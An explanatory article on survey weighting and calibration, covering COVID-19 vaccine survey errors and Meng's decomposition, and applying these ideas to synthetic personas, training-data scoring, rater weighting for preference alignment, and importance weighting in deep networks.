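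They therefore proposed versions with limits, in which $L\le w_i/d_i\le U$. In the original example, where 40% have degrees, a limit of $U=2$ lowers the weight of each of the ten younger people without degrees from 2.36 to 2. The other weights shift to 1 for younger graduates, 0.33 for older graduates and 1.33 for older people without degrees. Unlike simple trimming, this still matches all the totals exactly. Precision improves only slightly, with the effective sample size rising from 77 to 79.

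Suppose the pollster also wants no weight below 0.5. The 30 older graduates must then count for at least 15. That leaves at most 25 for younger graduates, so younger people without degrees must count for at least 25. There are only ten of them, so each would need a weight of at least 2.5, which is above the upper limit, and no set of weights meets all the conditions. Even without a lower limit, the upper limit would have to be at least 1.5, because the 40 people without degrees have to stand for 60.

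Large surveys often have this problem. Williams and Savitsky (2019), in *Optimization of Survey Weights under a Large Number of Conflicting Constraints*, describe the 2014 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, whose statisticians hoped to match 267 totals in New England with 5,791 respondents but matched 196. Four of the groups had no respondents, overlaps between groups ruled out several more totals, and limits on the weights ruled out others. The losses were greatest in the finest groups, where the statisticians kept 12 of the 50 totals for combinations of state, age and race. Williams and Savitsky propose treating some totals as soft targets, with a penalty for missing them, so that the software can find a compromise and report which totals conflict.

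### What calibration needs

The first requirement is that the totals are correct and measure the same thing as the survey. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of income, which a telephone survey may measure with one question and a census with a series of questions. Weighting the survey to match the census could then introduce an error.

Calibration also requires respondents in every group, preferably more than one or two, as the USC poll showed. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, recommends at least 50 respondents in each group, and Battaglia and colleagues suggest considering whether to merge any category that makes up less than about 2% of the sample.

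As Gelman pointed out about the USC poll, the weighting variables must explain the outcome well enough that respondents in each group resemble non-respondents. This requirement is the hardest to check. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, study a survey of 4,364 women on Twitter, all married to men, of whom 46% had kept their surnames. Raking the sample to the US population by age, education, state and decade of marriage lowers the figure to 26%, with some weights above 30. MRP, the modelling approach that Gelman recommended for the USC poll, gives 29%. Both corrections assume that women on Twitter make the same choice as other women of the same age, education, state and decade of marriage, which the survey itself cannot confirm.

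Kolenikov shows what happens when that assumption fails, using a simulated survey of university alumni in which women were more likely to respond. Among the 2007 bachelor's graduates originally selected for the survey, 48% were men. After weighting by year and degree, the group's total was exactly right at 10,000, but the estimated share of men was 37%. Men and women in the group had the same weight, so the weighting could not correct for the difference in their response rates. Adjusting for gender as well raised the estimate to 44%. Kish's design effect was only about 1.1 in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem.

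### Three surveys of the same vaccinations

In the first half of 2021, several US surveys asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses that states reported, so the true figure was known fairly well, which is rare for a survey question. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count. None of the three had used that count in its weighting.

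| Survey | Responses | Design effect | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 1.4–1.5 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | 4.4–4.8 | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | 1.1–1.2 | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. By Kish's formula, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of at least 165,000, which implies a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. The survey's actual error was about 70 times as large. The CDC's count was imperfect, but Bradley and colleagues found that even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey still overestimated uptake by at least 14 points.

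They also calculated a second effective sample size that accounts for bias, defined as the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error as the survey. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's was below 10. When half the population is vaccinated, a random sample of ten people has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, close to the survey's actual error.

The survey's organisers had warned against relying on its point estimates and said it was meant for comparing places, times and groups. But the survey exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign as well as its level, because the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Comparisons between states were poor at first but improved. The rank correlation between the survey's ordering of the states and the CDC's, where 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

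### Meng's decomposition

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of the paper's authors, had published a formula in 2018 that explains how so large a survey can do so badly. If $n$ people out of a population of $N$ answer, the error of their average is

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\hat\rho_{Y,R}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_Y.$$

The first factor measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer, $Y$, and whether the survey recorded it, $R$. The middle factor measures data quantity and shrinks to zero as the survey approaches a full census. The last factor, $\sigma_Y$, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. Meng calls it problem difficulty, because an average is easy to estimate if everyone's answers are alike.

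In a large country, even a very small correlation between being vaccinated and responding can make a survey badly wrong. Suppose 250,000 of 255 million adults respond and half of all adults are vaccinated. The middle factor is about 32 and the last is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. The correlation would be that large if one in 770 vaccinated people responded and one in 1,500 unvaccinated people did. In a simple random sample it would typically be about 0.00006, because only chance would link being vaccinated to being selected.

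The same figures give the tiny effective sample size. A random sample of $m$ people has a mean squared error of about $\sigma_Y^2/m$. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error and solving for $m$ gives

$$m\approx\frac{n}{N-n}\times\frac{1}{\hat\rho_{Y,R}^2},$$

which is about $0.001\times10{,}000$, or 10.

More data reduces the error by shrinking the formula's middle factor, but only if the correlation stays the same. If vaccinated people remain twice as likely to respond, the correlation rises as the survey grows, and the two changes cancel. Meng summed up this paradox as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". For example, surveys of 1,000 and 250,000 people would both put vaccination at about two-thirds instead of 50%, but the reported margin of error would be about 3 points for the smaller survey and about 0.2 points for the larger one.

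Bradley and colleagues also give a version of the formula for weighted estimates. In this version, good weights reduce the correlation, while uneven weights increase the middle factor, much as they increase Kish's design effect.

### Why the weights did not help enough

The Facebook survey's weights adjusted for age, gender, state and some other attributes of Facebook users, but not for education or race. In late March, people with no education beyond high school made up 39% of US adults but 19% of the survey's respondents, and weighting raised that to 21%. Black adults were 12% of the population and 6% of the sample, before and after weighting. In the Household Pulse, 39% of people with a high school education reported being vaccinated, compared with 67% of those with postgraduate degrees.

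Weighting by education as well would have helped the Facebook survey only a little. If each education group was vaccinated at the rate found in the Household Pulse, the Facebook survey's educational mix inflated its estimate by about 3 points, out of a total overestimate of 11 at the time. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, which raised the high school group from 14% of its sample to the correct 39%, but its estimate was still 14 points too high in May.

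Bradley and colleagues tested the role of the weights more directly by reweighting one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender. This increased its error by just 1 point, to an overestimate of 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of the difference must therefore have come from who the surveys reached and who responded. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Only 21 of the 995 respondents in that wave came from this offline group, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point. The Facebook survey could reach only active Facebook users, and the Household Pulse could reach only the households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address, about 81% of the total.

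The remaining error probably involved characteristics that neither large survey weighted by. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship, which neither survey asked about, and living in a rural area, which USC had also missed in 2016. They could not say how much each contributed.

Small surveys are not always more accurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine had significant errors, 24 of them overestimates, and the median error was 9.8 points. Results from India follow the US pattern more closely. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a weighted Facebook survey there, with about 25,000 respondents a week, overestimated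 uptake by 37 points on average, while a survey of about 2,700 people was 14 points too high.

From June 2021, the polling organisation AP–NORC corrected its COVID-19 surveys by weighting them to the CDC's vaccination count, so the estimate of first doses had to match that count. But a pollster can do this only when the true figure is already known, and it does not guarantee that the survey's other estimates are right.

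### Weighting a million synthetic Koreans

Calibration can also be applied to fictitious people. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-Korea, released in April 2026, is a set of one million fictitious Koreans, each with a sex, age, province, occupation and written description. Researchers can have a language model play such personas and answer survey questions. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) compared NVIDIA's personas with South Korea's resident register across 204 combinations of sex, age group and province.

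The personas were already close to the population. No group made up of these combinations had a share off by more than 1.81 percentage points. The main discrepancy was that people aged 70 and over made up 15.2% of the personas and 16.3% of registered residents. Raking reduced the maximum discrepancy to 0.73 points, and weighting each of the 204 combinations separately eliminated it. Neither method needed large weights. The raking weights ran from 0.91 to 1.09, with a design effect of 1.002.

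The second method worked because each of the 204 combinations contained at least one persona. With five-year age groups, one of the 544 combinations was empty, and with single years of age, 25 of the 2,754 were empty. A researcher who needs people from an empty combination must merge ages or generate more personas.

The personas' apparent accuracy depended on which official figures Song and Hong chose as the known totals. Against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, the personas were off by at most 0.56 points before any weighting. The register had shifted by 1.6 points between January 2025 and April 2026 as the population aged.

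The weights aligned sex, age and province, but not education, occupation or the written descriptions. They also could not change how a model answers when it plays a persona. Song and Hong did not test those answers, but they cite evidence that language models make members of a group seem more alike than they are. If a model gives nearly every Seoul woman over 70 the same opinions, increasing those personas' weight makes those opinions count for more without adding the missing variety.

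### Scores for training data

When a developer weights documents by a score for how harmful or desirable they are, the score works like age or education in a survey. The weights can change how much each score level counts, but not the mix of documents within each level.

Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 documents as harmful, mostly because of abusive language. Of those 100, 60 actually encourage harmful behaviour. The 900 unflagged documents include another 45 that do, by explaining in polite language how to deceive people. In the full dataset, 10.5% of documents therefore encourage harm. Removing every flagged document reduces this to 45 out of 900, or 5%. Weights based only on the flag can't reduce it further, since any weighted mixture of the two groups has a harmful share between 5% and 60%. Collecting ten times as many documents would not help if the classifier makes the same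 mistakes on them.

Reducing the share below 5% requires a classifier that can recognise polite deception. Reweighting also can't add missing examples, so if the data contains no examples of someone refusing to help with a deception, a developer has to find or write some.

Bradley and colleagues could measure the vaccine surveys' errors because the CDC had counted vaccinations independently. A developer also needs a check that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as having people read a random sample of the unflagged documents or testing the trained model's behaviour without using the classifier. Otherwise, the check will overlook the same documents that the classifier missed.

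## Weighting human raters to match a population

Post-training depends heavily on people who judge text, for example by marking comments as offensive or harmless, or by picking the better of two model answers. Developers usually recruit these raters through online work platforms, so they may differ from the public as much as volunteers in an online survey do. If groups also judge the same text differently, the model learns the values of whoever signed up. The remedy from survey statistics is to give more weight to groups with too few raters.

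### Copying the judgments of scarce raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned this remedy into a method called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. As in a survey, each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose half the population is quick to take offence and half is slow, but only three of a tweet's nine raters are from the quick half. The slow raters each get a weight of $0.5\div(2/3)=0.75$ and the quick ones $0.5\div(1/3)=1.5$. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives the whole numbers 1 and 2, so PAIR adds one copy of each quick rater's judgment. The nine judgments become twelve, six from each half.

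A judgment can only be copied a whole number of times, so PAIR rounds the rescaled weights. A weight of 1.4 becomes 1 and has no effect unless the developer first multiplies all the weights by a larger factor. The copies also add no information. Kish's formula gives the twelve judgments an effective sample size of 8, one fewer than the original nine.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. They took twelve people's judgments of whether each tweet was offensive and whether it was hate speech, and treated the share who said yes as a probability. They then simulated two types of rater, one with a lower chance of saying yes than this share and one with a higher chance. They varied the size of this shift from 5 to 30 percentage points. They built four datasets from these raters. The last column of the table shows how often, on average, the raters would call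 a tweet offensive if its original share was 50% and the shift was 30 points.

| Dataset | Slow raters per tweet | Quick raters per tweet | Average share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | 35% |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice | 50% |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset to estimate the probability that a rater would say yes. For offensive language, training on the adjusted data gave estimates about as accurate as training on the representative data, whatever the size of the shift. The unbalanced datasets gave worse estimates, and the error grew with the shift. But the accuracy of the models' final yes-or-no answers barely differed, so a developer who checked only those answers would have missed the problem. A tweet still gets a yes if its estimated probability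 is 70% instead of 80%.

PAIR brought no clear gain for hate speech, which made up only about 17% of the judgments. For medium-sized shifts, the unbalanced data gave better estimates than the representative data. This is probably partly because the simulation can't lower a probability below zero. If no one called a tweet hateful, a 20-point shift leaves the slow raters at 0% and moves the quick ones to 20%. A representative mix then averages 10% and the unbalanced mix about 7%, which is closer to the original share of zero used for scoring. When Eckman and colleagues kept only tweets with an original share between 40% and 60%, where this cannot happen, PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech too.

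Group membership explained every systematic difference between the simulated raters. As Eckman and colleagues warn, weighting real raters reduces bias only if the characteristics used for the weights are related to the judgments.

### A lottery over representative panels

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) weighted real raters, using data from PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the work platform Prolific. The participants answered a survey about themselves and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them about values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer with a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. PRISM includes UK and US samples matched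 to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the full group was disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

Sana and colleagues converted the scores into preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. Four answers with different scores make six pairs, and a gap of one point counts as much as a gap of ninety. This gave 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters.

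To match these raters to US adults, Sana and colleagues borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers choose members by lot, a practice called sortition, and set quotas so that the assembly resembles the public. Sana and colleagues set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each category to miss its target by up to a tenth. If half of adults are women, for instance, a panel of 145 needs between 66 and 79 women. The largest panel the pool could fill within these quotas had 145 members.

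Many panels meet the quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm gives each panel a probability that maximizes the smallest chance any rater has of getting a seat, then the second smallest, and so on. Two raters with the same seven characteristics have the same chance.

Sana and colleagues used this lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel is a single panel drawn from it, and training uses only its members' pairs. The Soft Panel keeps everyone and weights each rater by the chance of getting a seat, $\pi_i$. Both schemes first average the loss over each rater's own pairs, so someone who supplied 80 pairs has no more influence than someone who supplied 20. If $L_i$ is this average for rater $i$, $S$ is the panel and $k$ is its size, the two losses are

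$$L_{\text{hard}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i,\qquad L_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i.$$

The soft loss equals the average of the hard loss over all possible draws. Rater $i$ adds $L_i/k$ to the hard loss when on the panel and nothing otherwise, so the rater's average contribution is $\pi_iL_i/k$. Summing these contributions over all raters gives the soft loss.

For example, if a pool has two young raters and one old rater, and each panel needs one of each, the old rater is on every panel and each young rater is on half of them. The old rater's weight is therefore 1, and each young rater's is 0.5. PAIR gave the same two-to-one weighting to a group with half the population but a third of the raters.

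A survey statistician divides by each person's chance of selection to undo the effect of how people got into the data. The Soft Panel multiplies by that chance instead, because the chances in its lottery describe the target.

Sana and colleagues do not report how uneven the Soft Panel's weights were, but the lottery limits how uneven they could be. No rater's chance can exceed 1, and the average is 145/1,394, or about 0.10, so no rater can count for more than 9.6 times the average. That is about a third of the Illinois man's weight in the USC poll. The effective number of raters must also be at least 145. The chances add up to 145, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the squares add up to at most 145. Kish's formula then gives at least $145^2/145=145$.

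### Testing the panels against a public constitution

Sana and colleagues trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. They started from Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using the base version, which has had no post-training.

They judged the results against a "constitution" of 75 clauses about how an AI should behave. About 1,000 US adults, broadly representative of the population, had proposed and voted on its rules in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause. Each model answered all 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each one five times, in shuffled order.

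The table includes the untrained base model and a model trained on PRISM's US sample. The last column shows how many of the other four models each model beat on average. Every trained model received the same 3,538 updates, so the number of passes over each dataset depends on its size.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Raters | Passes over the pairs | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 5,737 | 145 | About 20 | 2.46 |
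| PRISM's US sample | 9,541 | 230 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All pairs, unweighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Soft Panel model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval: 50.6% to 53.4%). The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time. The four trained versions ranked in the same order with two smaller Llama models, but the gap between soft and unweighted training was smaller.

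The Soft Panel's small lead may not come entirely from the demographic weights. The unweighted run counted every pair equally, so people who supplied more pairs had more influence, and the Soft Panel run removed that advantage too. The confidence intervals also account only for chance variation in the questions and rankings, and another training run or another panel could have given a different result.

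### Why equal objectives gave different models

The proof concerns the average over all panels, but the experiment used only one. On an issue that divides people evenly, the share of 145 randomly chosen people who take one side typically differs from the share in the whole population by about 4 percentage points. The Hard Panel's members may have happened to agree with the constitution more than a typical panel would. Training on several panels would show how much the result depends on which panel is drawn. Even then, the average of the resulting models might not match the Soft Panel model, because averaging losses before training is different from averaging models after it.

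The Hard Panel model also went through each of its pairs about 20 times, and its parameters moved about 15% further from the base model's than the unweighted model's did. A base model is not yet good at answering questions, so a model that has moved further from it may give better answers on any subject without having values closer to the public's.

Sana and colleagues checked this by retraining the Hard Panel model with 2,200 updates and the US-sample model with 2,100, which made the size of the change similar to that of the other two. The order stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over unweighted training shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50 rivals beaten, so the size of the change explains little of the gap. But the retrained model still saw each pair about 12 times, so the check does not rule out an effect of repetition. A better control would be a model trained in the same way on a panel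 of 145 raters drawn without quotas.

There is another reason to doubt that the quotas caused the gain. Sana and colleagues matched the panel to American demographics but drew it from PRISM's worldwide pool, so only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. The model from this largely foreign panel still fitted an American constitution better than the model from PRISM's US sample, winning 57.6% of their direct comparisons.

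The Soft Panel's weights may have affected training less than their values suggest, because the software divided each batch's weighted loss by the total weight in that batch. In a batch of one pair, the weight would cancel out. Based on the number of updates, batches held about 33 pairs, so the weights probably lost little influence, but any reduction would have made the Soft Panel's training run more like an unweighted one.

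*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the paper for ICML 2026, adds a second preference dataset and describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel discards a lot of higher-quality data.

### Demographics as a proxy for values

Demographic weights can do little if people of the same age, sex and education have very different values. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individuals' ratings of texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. When the model was trained on some of a person's ratings, adding that person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions of the rest, but adding an identification number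 improved them much more. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, the four characteristics added almost nothing to the text alone. The improvement in the first case came mainly from unusual combinations of characteristics that identified individuals.

This evidence is not conclusive. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that richer combinations of characteristics explain a substantial part of the variation. A characteristic that predicts little about any one person can also still affect a group's average.

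Ali, Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*). Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. But members of the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

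They also trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 percentage points in toxicity. In emotional awareness, the difference was 4.7 points between models trained on White and Black raters, and 5.0 points between those trained on liberals and conservatives. Each of these models was trained entirely on one group, while reweighting usually changes a group's share by much less. If the effect is proportional to the share, raising women from 40% to 50% of the weight would change the toxicity result by only about a third of a point, which would fit the Soft Panel's small lead. The largest difference was political, but Sana and colleagues had no quota for politics, and both large vaccine surveys had also left it out of their weights.

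*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives another reason to use representative raters, one that does not depend on how well demographics predict values. If raters only provide evidence about which answers are good, a developer could ignore demographics and learn a weight for each pair from a small trusted set. But if raters have some authority to decide how a model should behave, that authority presumably comes partly from representing the community as a "mini-legislature". It may also be important to give a small minority more influence than its share of the population, which weights based on population shares would not give it.

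### What a weighted majority leaves out

A legislature needs a voting rule as well as members. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which used PRISM data and simulated raters, found that the choice of members and the choice of rule can both substantially affect the outcome, especially when the members disagree.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another to show how a slight majority can determine every response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict people's choices and then trains the assistant to earn a high reward. If nothing else restrains it, the assistant learns to give the first answer every time. Weights that correct the first group's share from 60% to 51% would not change this result.

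DPO is less extreme because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and a share $p$ of the weighted raters prefers the first, then with unlimited data the trained model gives the two answers in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Sana and colleagues used, a 60% majority gets its answer 98% of the time and a 51% majority gets it 60% of the time. Correct weights therefore matter a great deal near an even split. But if the true split really is 60 to 40, the minority gets its answer only 2% of the time, however accurate the weights are. Real training usually stops short of this limit.

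Kim and colleagues propose giving each answer roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best. Preference pairs don't provide that number, but they do set an upper limit on it. If 70% of people prefer answer B to answer A, at most 30% can like A best. The method finds this limit for every answer and sets each answer's probability in proportion to its limit. It needs no information about which group a rater belongs to.

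In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF chose films that people preferred to a random alternative 78% of the time, but never recommended some films that people ranked first. The proportional method lowered that rate to 60% and gave every film at least about half its proportional share. This trade-off may be reasonable for films, but it is much less attractive for safety, because if 5% of raters like a harmful answer best, a perfectly proportional model gives that answer 5% of the time.

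Counting preferences also ignores how strong they are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three equally large groups who read summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value to readers, but DPO favours medium ones because they narrowly win more comparisons. The paper proves that no method can reliably use anonymous preference pairs to find the answer with the highest average value. Knowing just which pairs came from the same person allows some improvement. PRISM records who gave each rating and how high it was, although one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's.

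Some developers combine raters' judgments into a single majority label before training, which can remove a minority's views before reweighting. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that most demographic groups consistently consider unsafe some kinds of text that the majority labels safe. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority vote.

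Another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to satisfy the least satisfied group as well as possible. This protects a minority regardless of its size, but the developer still has to learn what the minority wants from the data that the minority supplied. In a test reported in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the minority's satisfaction fell by 12% when its share of the data dropped from 20% to 1%. It fell by less than 6% with a method that also learns from what the groups have in common, much as weight smoothing in surveys uses the answers of similar groups.

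## Image classifiers in which the weights stopped mattering

The rater weights in Sana and colleagues' Soft Panel changed the model only slightly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that far more extreme weights can end up changing nothing in neural networks large enough to fit every training example.

They trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 256:1 in favour of cats. Training ran for 1,000 passes through the data, and they repeated each weighting from nine random starting points.

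Early in training, the weights worked as intended, and networks labelled more test images as dogs when dogs had more weight. The differences then shrank, and by the end there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of images labelled as dogs. This was true both of new photographs of cats and dogs and of pictures of other things. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same answer, while networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. Each weighting's answer was a majority vote over its nine runs, which slightly inflates the 82% figure relative to the 78%.

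The effect of the weights faded slowly. The networks classified every training image correctly long before their predictions began to converge, and some needed up to 200 passes through the training data to settle. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 to stabilise. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), Vo and Truong ran a small replication with cats and dogs and found that weights of up to 128:1 no longer had an effect by about the 230th pass.

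Byrd and Lipton also tested the problem that survey statisticians use weights to correct, in which one group has too few members. They removed many of the images of one class and weighted the loss to compensate. After training, the network still favoured the class with more images, so the weighting had not reversed the effect of removing examples.

### Why the weights fade

A model too simple to fit every example has to get some wrong, and the weights affect which ones. Vo and Truong illustrate this with two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents. Logistic regression, which could only separate them with a straight line, kept favouring the class with more weight. A small neural network could separate the classes completely with a curve, and its final predictions did not depend on the weights.

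When a model can fit everything, many different boundaries classify the training data perfectly. Which one training approaches depends on the shape of the loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for two classes is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Here $m$ is the example's margin, meaning the model's score in favour of the right answer. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters, and every margin keeps growing. Once $m$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

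$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\log 100$, or about 4.6, from the example's margin. This shift matters a lot when margins are around 5 but very little when they are in the hundreds.

Suppose the only two training examples are points on a line, a cat at $-1$ with weight 1 and a dog at $+1$ with weight 100. Logistic regression gives each point $x$ the score $ax+b$ and labels it a dog if the score is positive, so the boundary lies at $-b/a$. The dog's margin is $a+b$ and the cat's is $a-b$. The table shows what happens when $a$ and $b$ start at zero and gradient descent reduces the weighted sum of the two losses with a learning rate of 0.001.

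| Steps | Dog's margin | Cat's margin | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 2.9 | −0.45 |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 5.3 | −0.30 |
| 1 million | 12.2 | 7.6 | −0.23 |
| 1 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | −0.14 |

The model classifies both examples correctly from the first step. After 1,000 steps, the dog's weight has pushed the boundary most of the way to the cat, so the model labels most of the space between them as dog. The gap between the two margins then settles at 4.6 while the margins keep growing, so the boundary drifts back towards zero, where equal weights would have kept it.

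Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the max-margin boundary, the one as far as possible from the nearest examples. It does so very slowly because the parameters grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain simply why weights cannot change this boundary. A whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating an example, and the copies lie in the same place as the original. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* extended the result to nonlinear networks, under further assumptions.

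### Stopping early and limiting the parameters

The argument relies on the parameters growing without limit. L2 regularisation prevents this by penalising large parameters in the loss. In the two-point example, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ holds the boundary permanently at $-0.33$ if $\lambda$ is 0.01, and at $-0.47$ if $\lambda$ is 0.1. Stopping early has a similar effect. A run that ends after 10,000 steps leaves the boundary at $-0.45$.

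The effect of a weight of 100 can depend on a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect in their image classifiers, but they objected that nobody knows how much regularisation gives the right amount of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not preserve the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of it in a second type of image classifier, though they could not explain exactly how.

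L2 regularisation does not reliably fix this either. As in the original study, it restored some of the weights' effect when Vo and Truong trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs. But it made no difference when one class was scarce, which is when a developer would most want weights to work.

Wang and colleagues instead used a loss that is inversely proportional to a power of the margin $m$, such as $1/m$, so multiplying it by 100 still matters when margins are large. With a $1/m$ loss, the boundary in the two-point example would settle at about $-0.65$. In image tests, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in accuracy. They also had to adjust the weights. In the case they analysed, the best weight was about the cube of the usual importance weight.

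### Why removing examples worked better

The max-margin argument does not apply to a weight of zero, which removes the example from training. The model can still fit an example with any positive weight, however small, and that example can still determine the boundary.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, showed how large the difference can be. In one task, a network had to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Most of the blond people in the data were women, so the network could do well on average by relying on gender. Blond men made up less than 1% of the photographs. Sagawa and colleagues gave each combination of hair colour and gender the same total weight, so a photograph of a blond man counted about 29 times as much as an average one, close to the weight of the Illinois man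 in the USC poll.

They then varied the size of the network and measured its error on the group it classified worst. The smallest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Larger networks made no training errors and did better on average, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. In a second task, with birds photographed against land or water, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

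Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. Suppose gender predicts hair colour correctly in 1,000 photographs and incorrectly in 50. A model that relies on gender has to memorise the 50 exceptions. A model that uses the hair itself might have to memorise 105 photographs, a tenth of the total, because the hair in them is hard to see. If training tends towards the solution that requires less memorising, it produces the model that relies on gender. Giving each exception a weight of 20 changes neither number. But if the developer randomly removes all but 50 of the 1,000 ordinary photographs, relying on gender still requires memorising 50, while using the hair now requires memorising 10.

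They supported this account with simulations and proved a version of it for linear models. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the celebrity photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the small network trained with weights on all the photographs.

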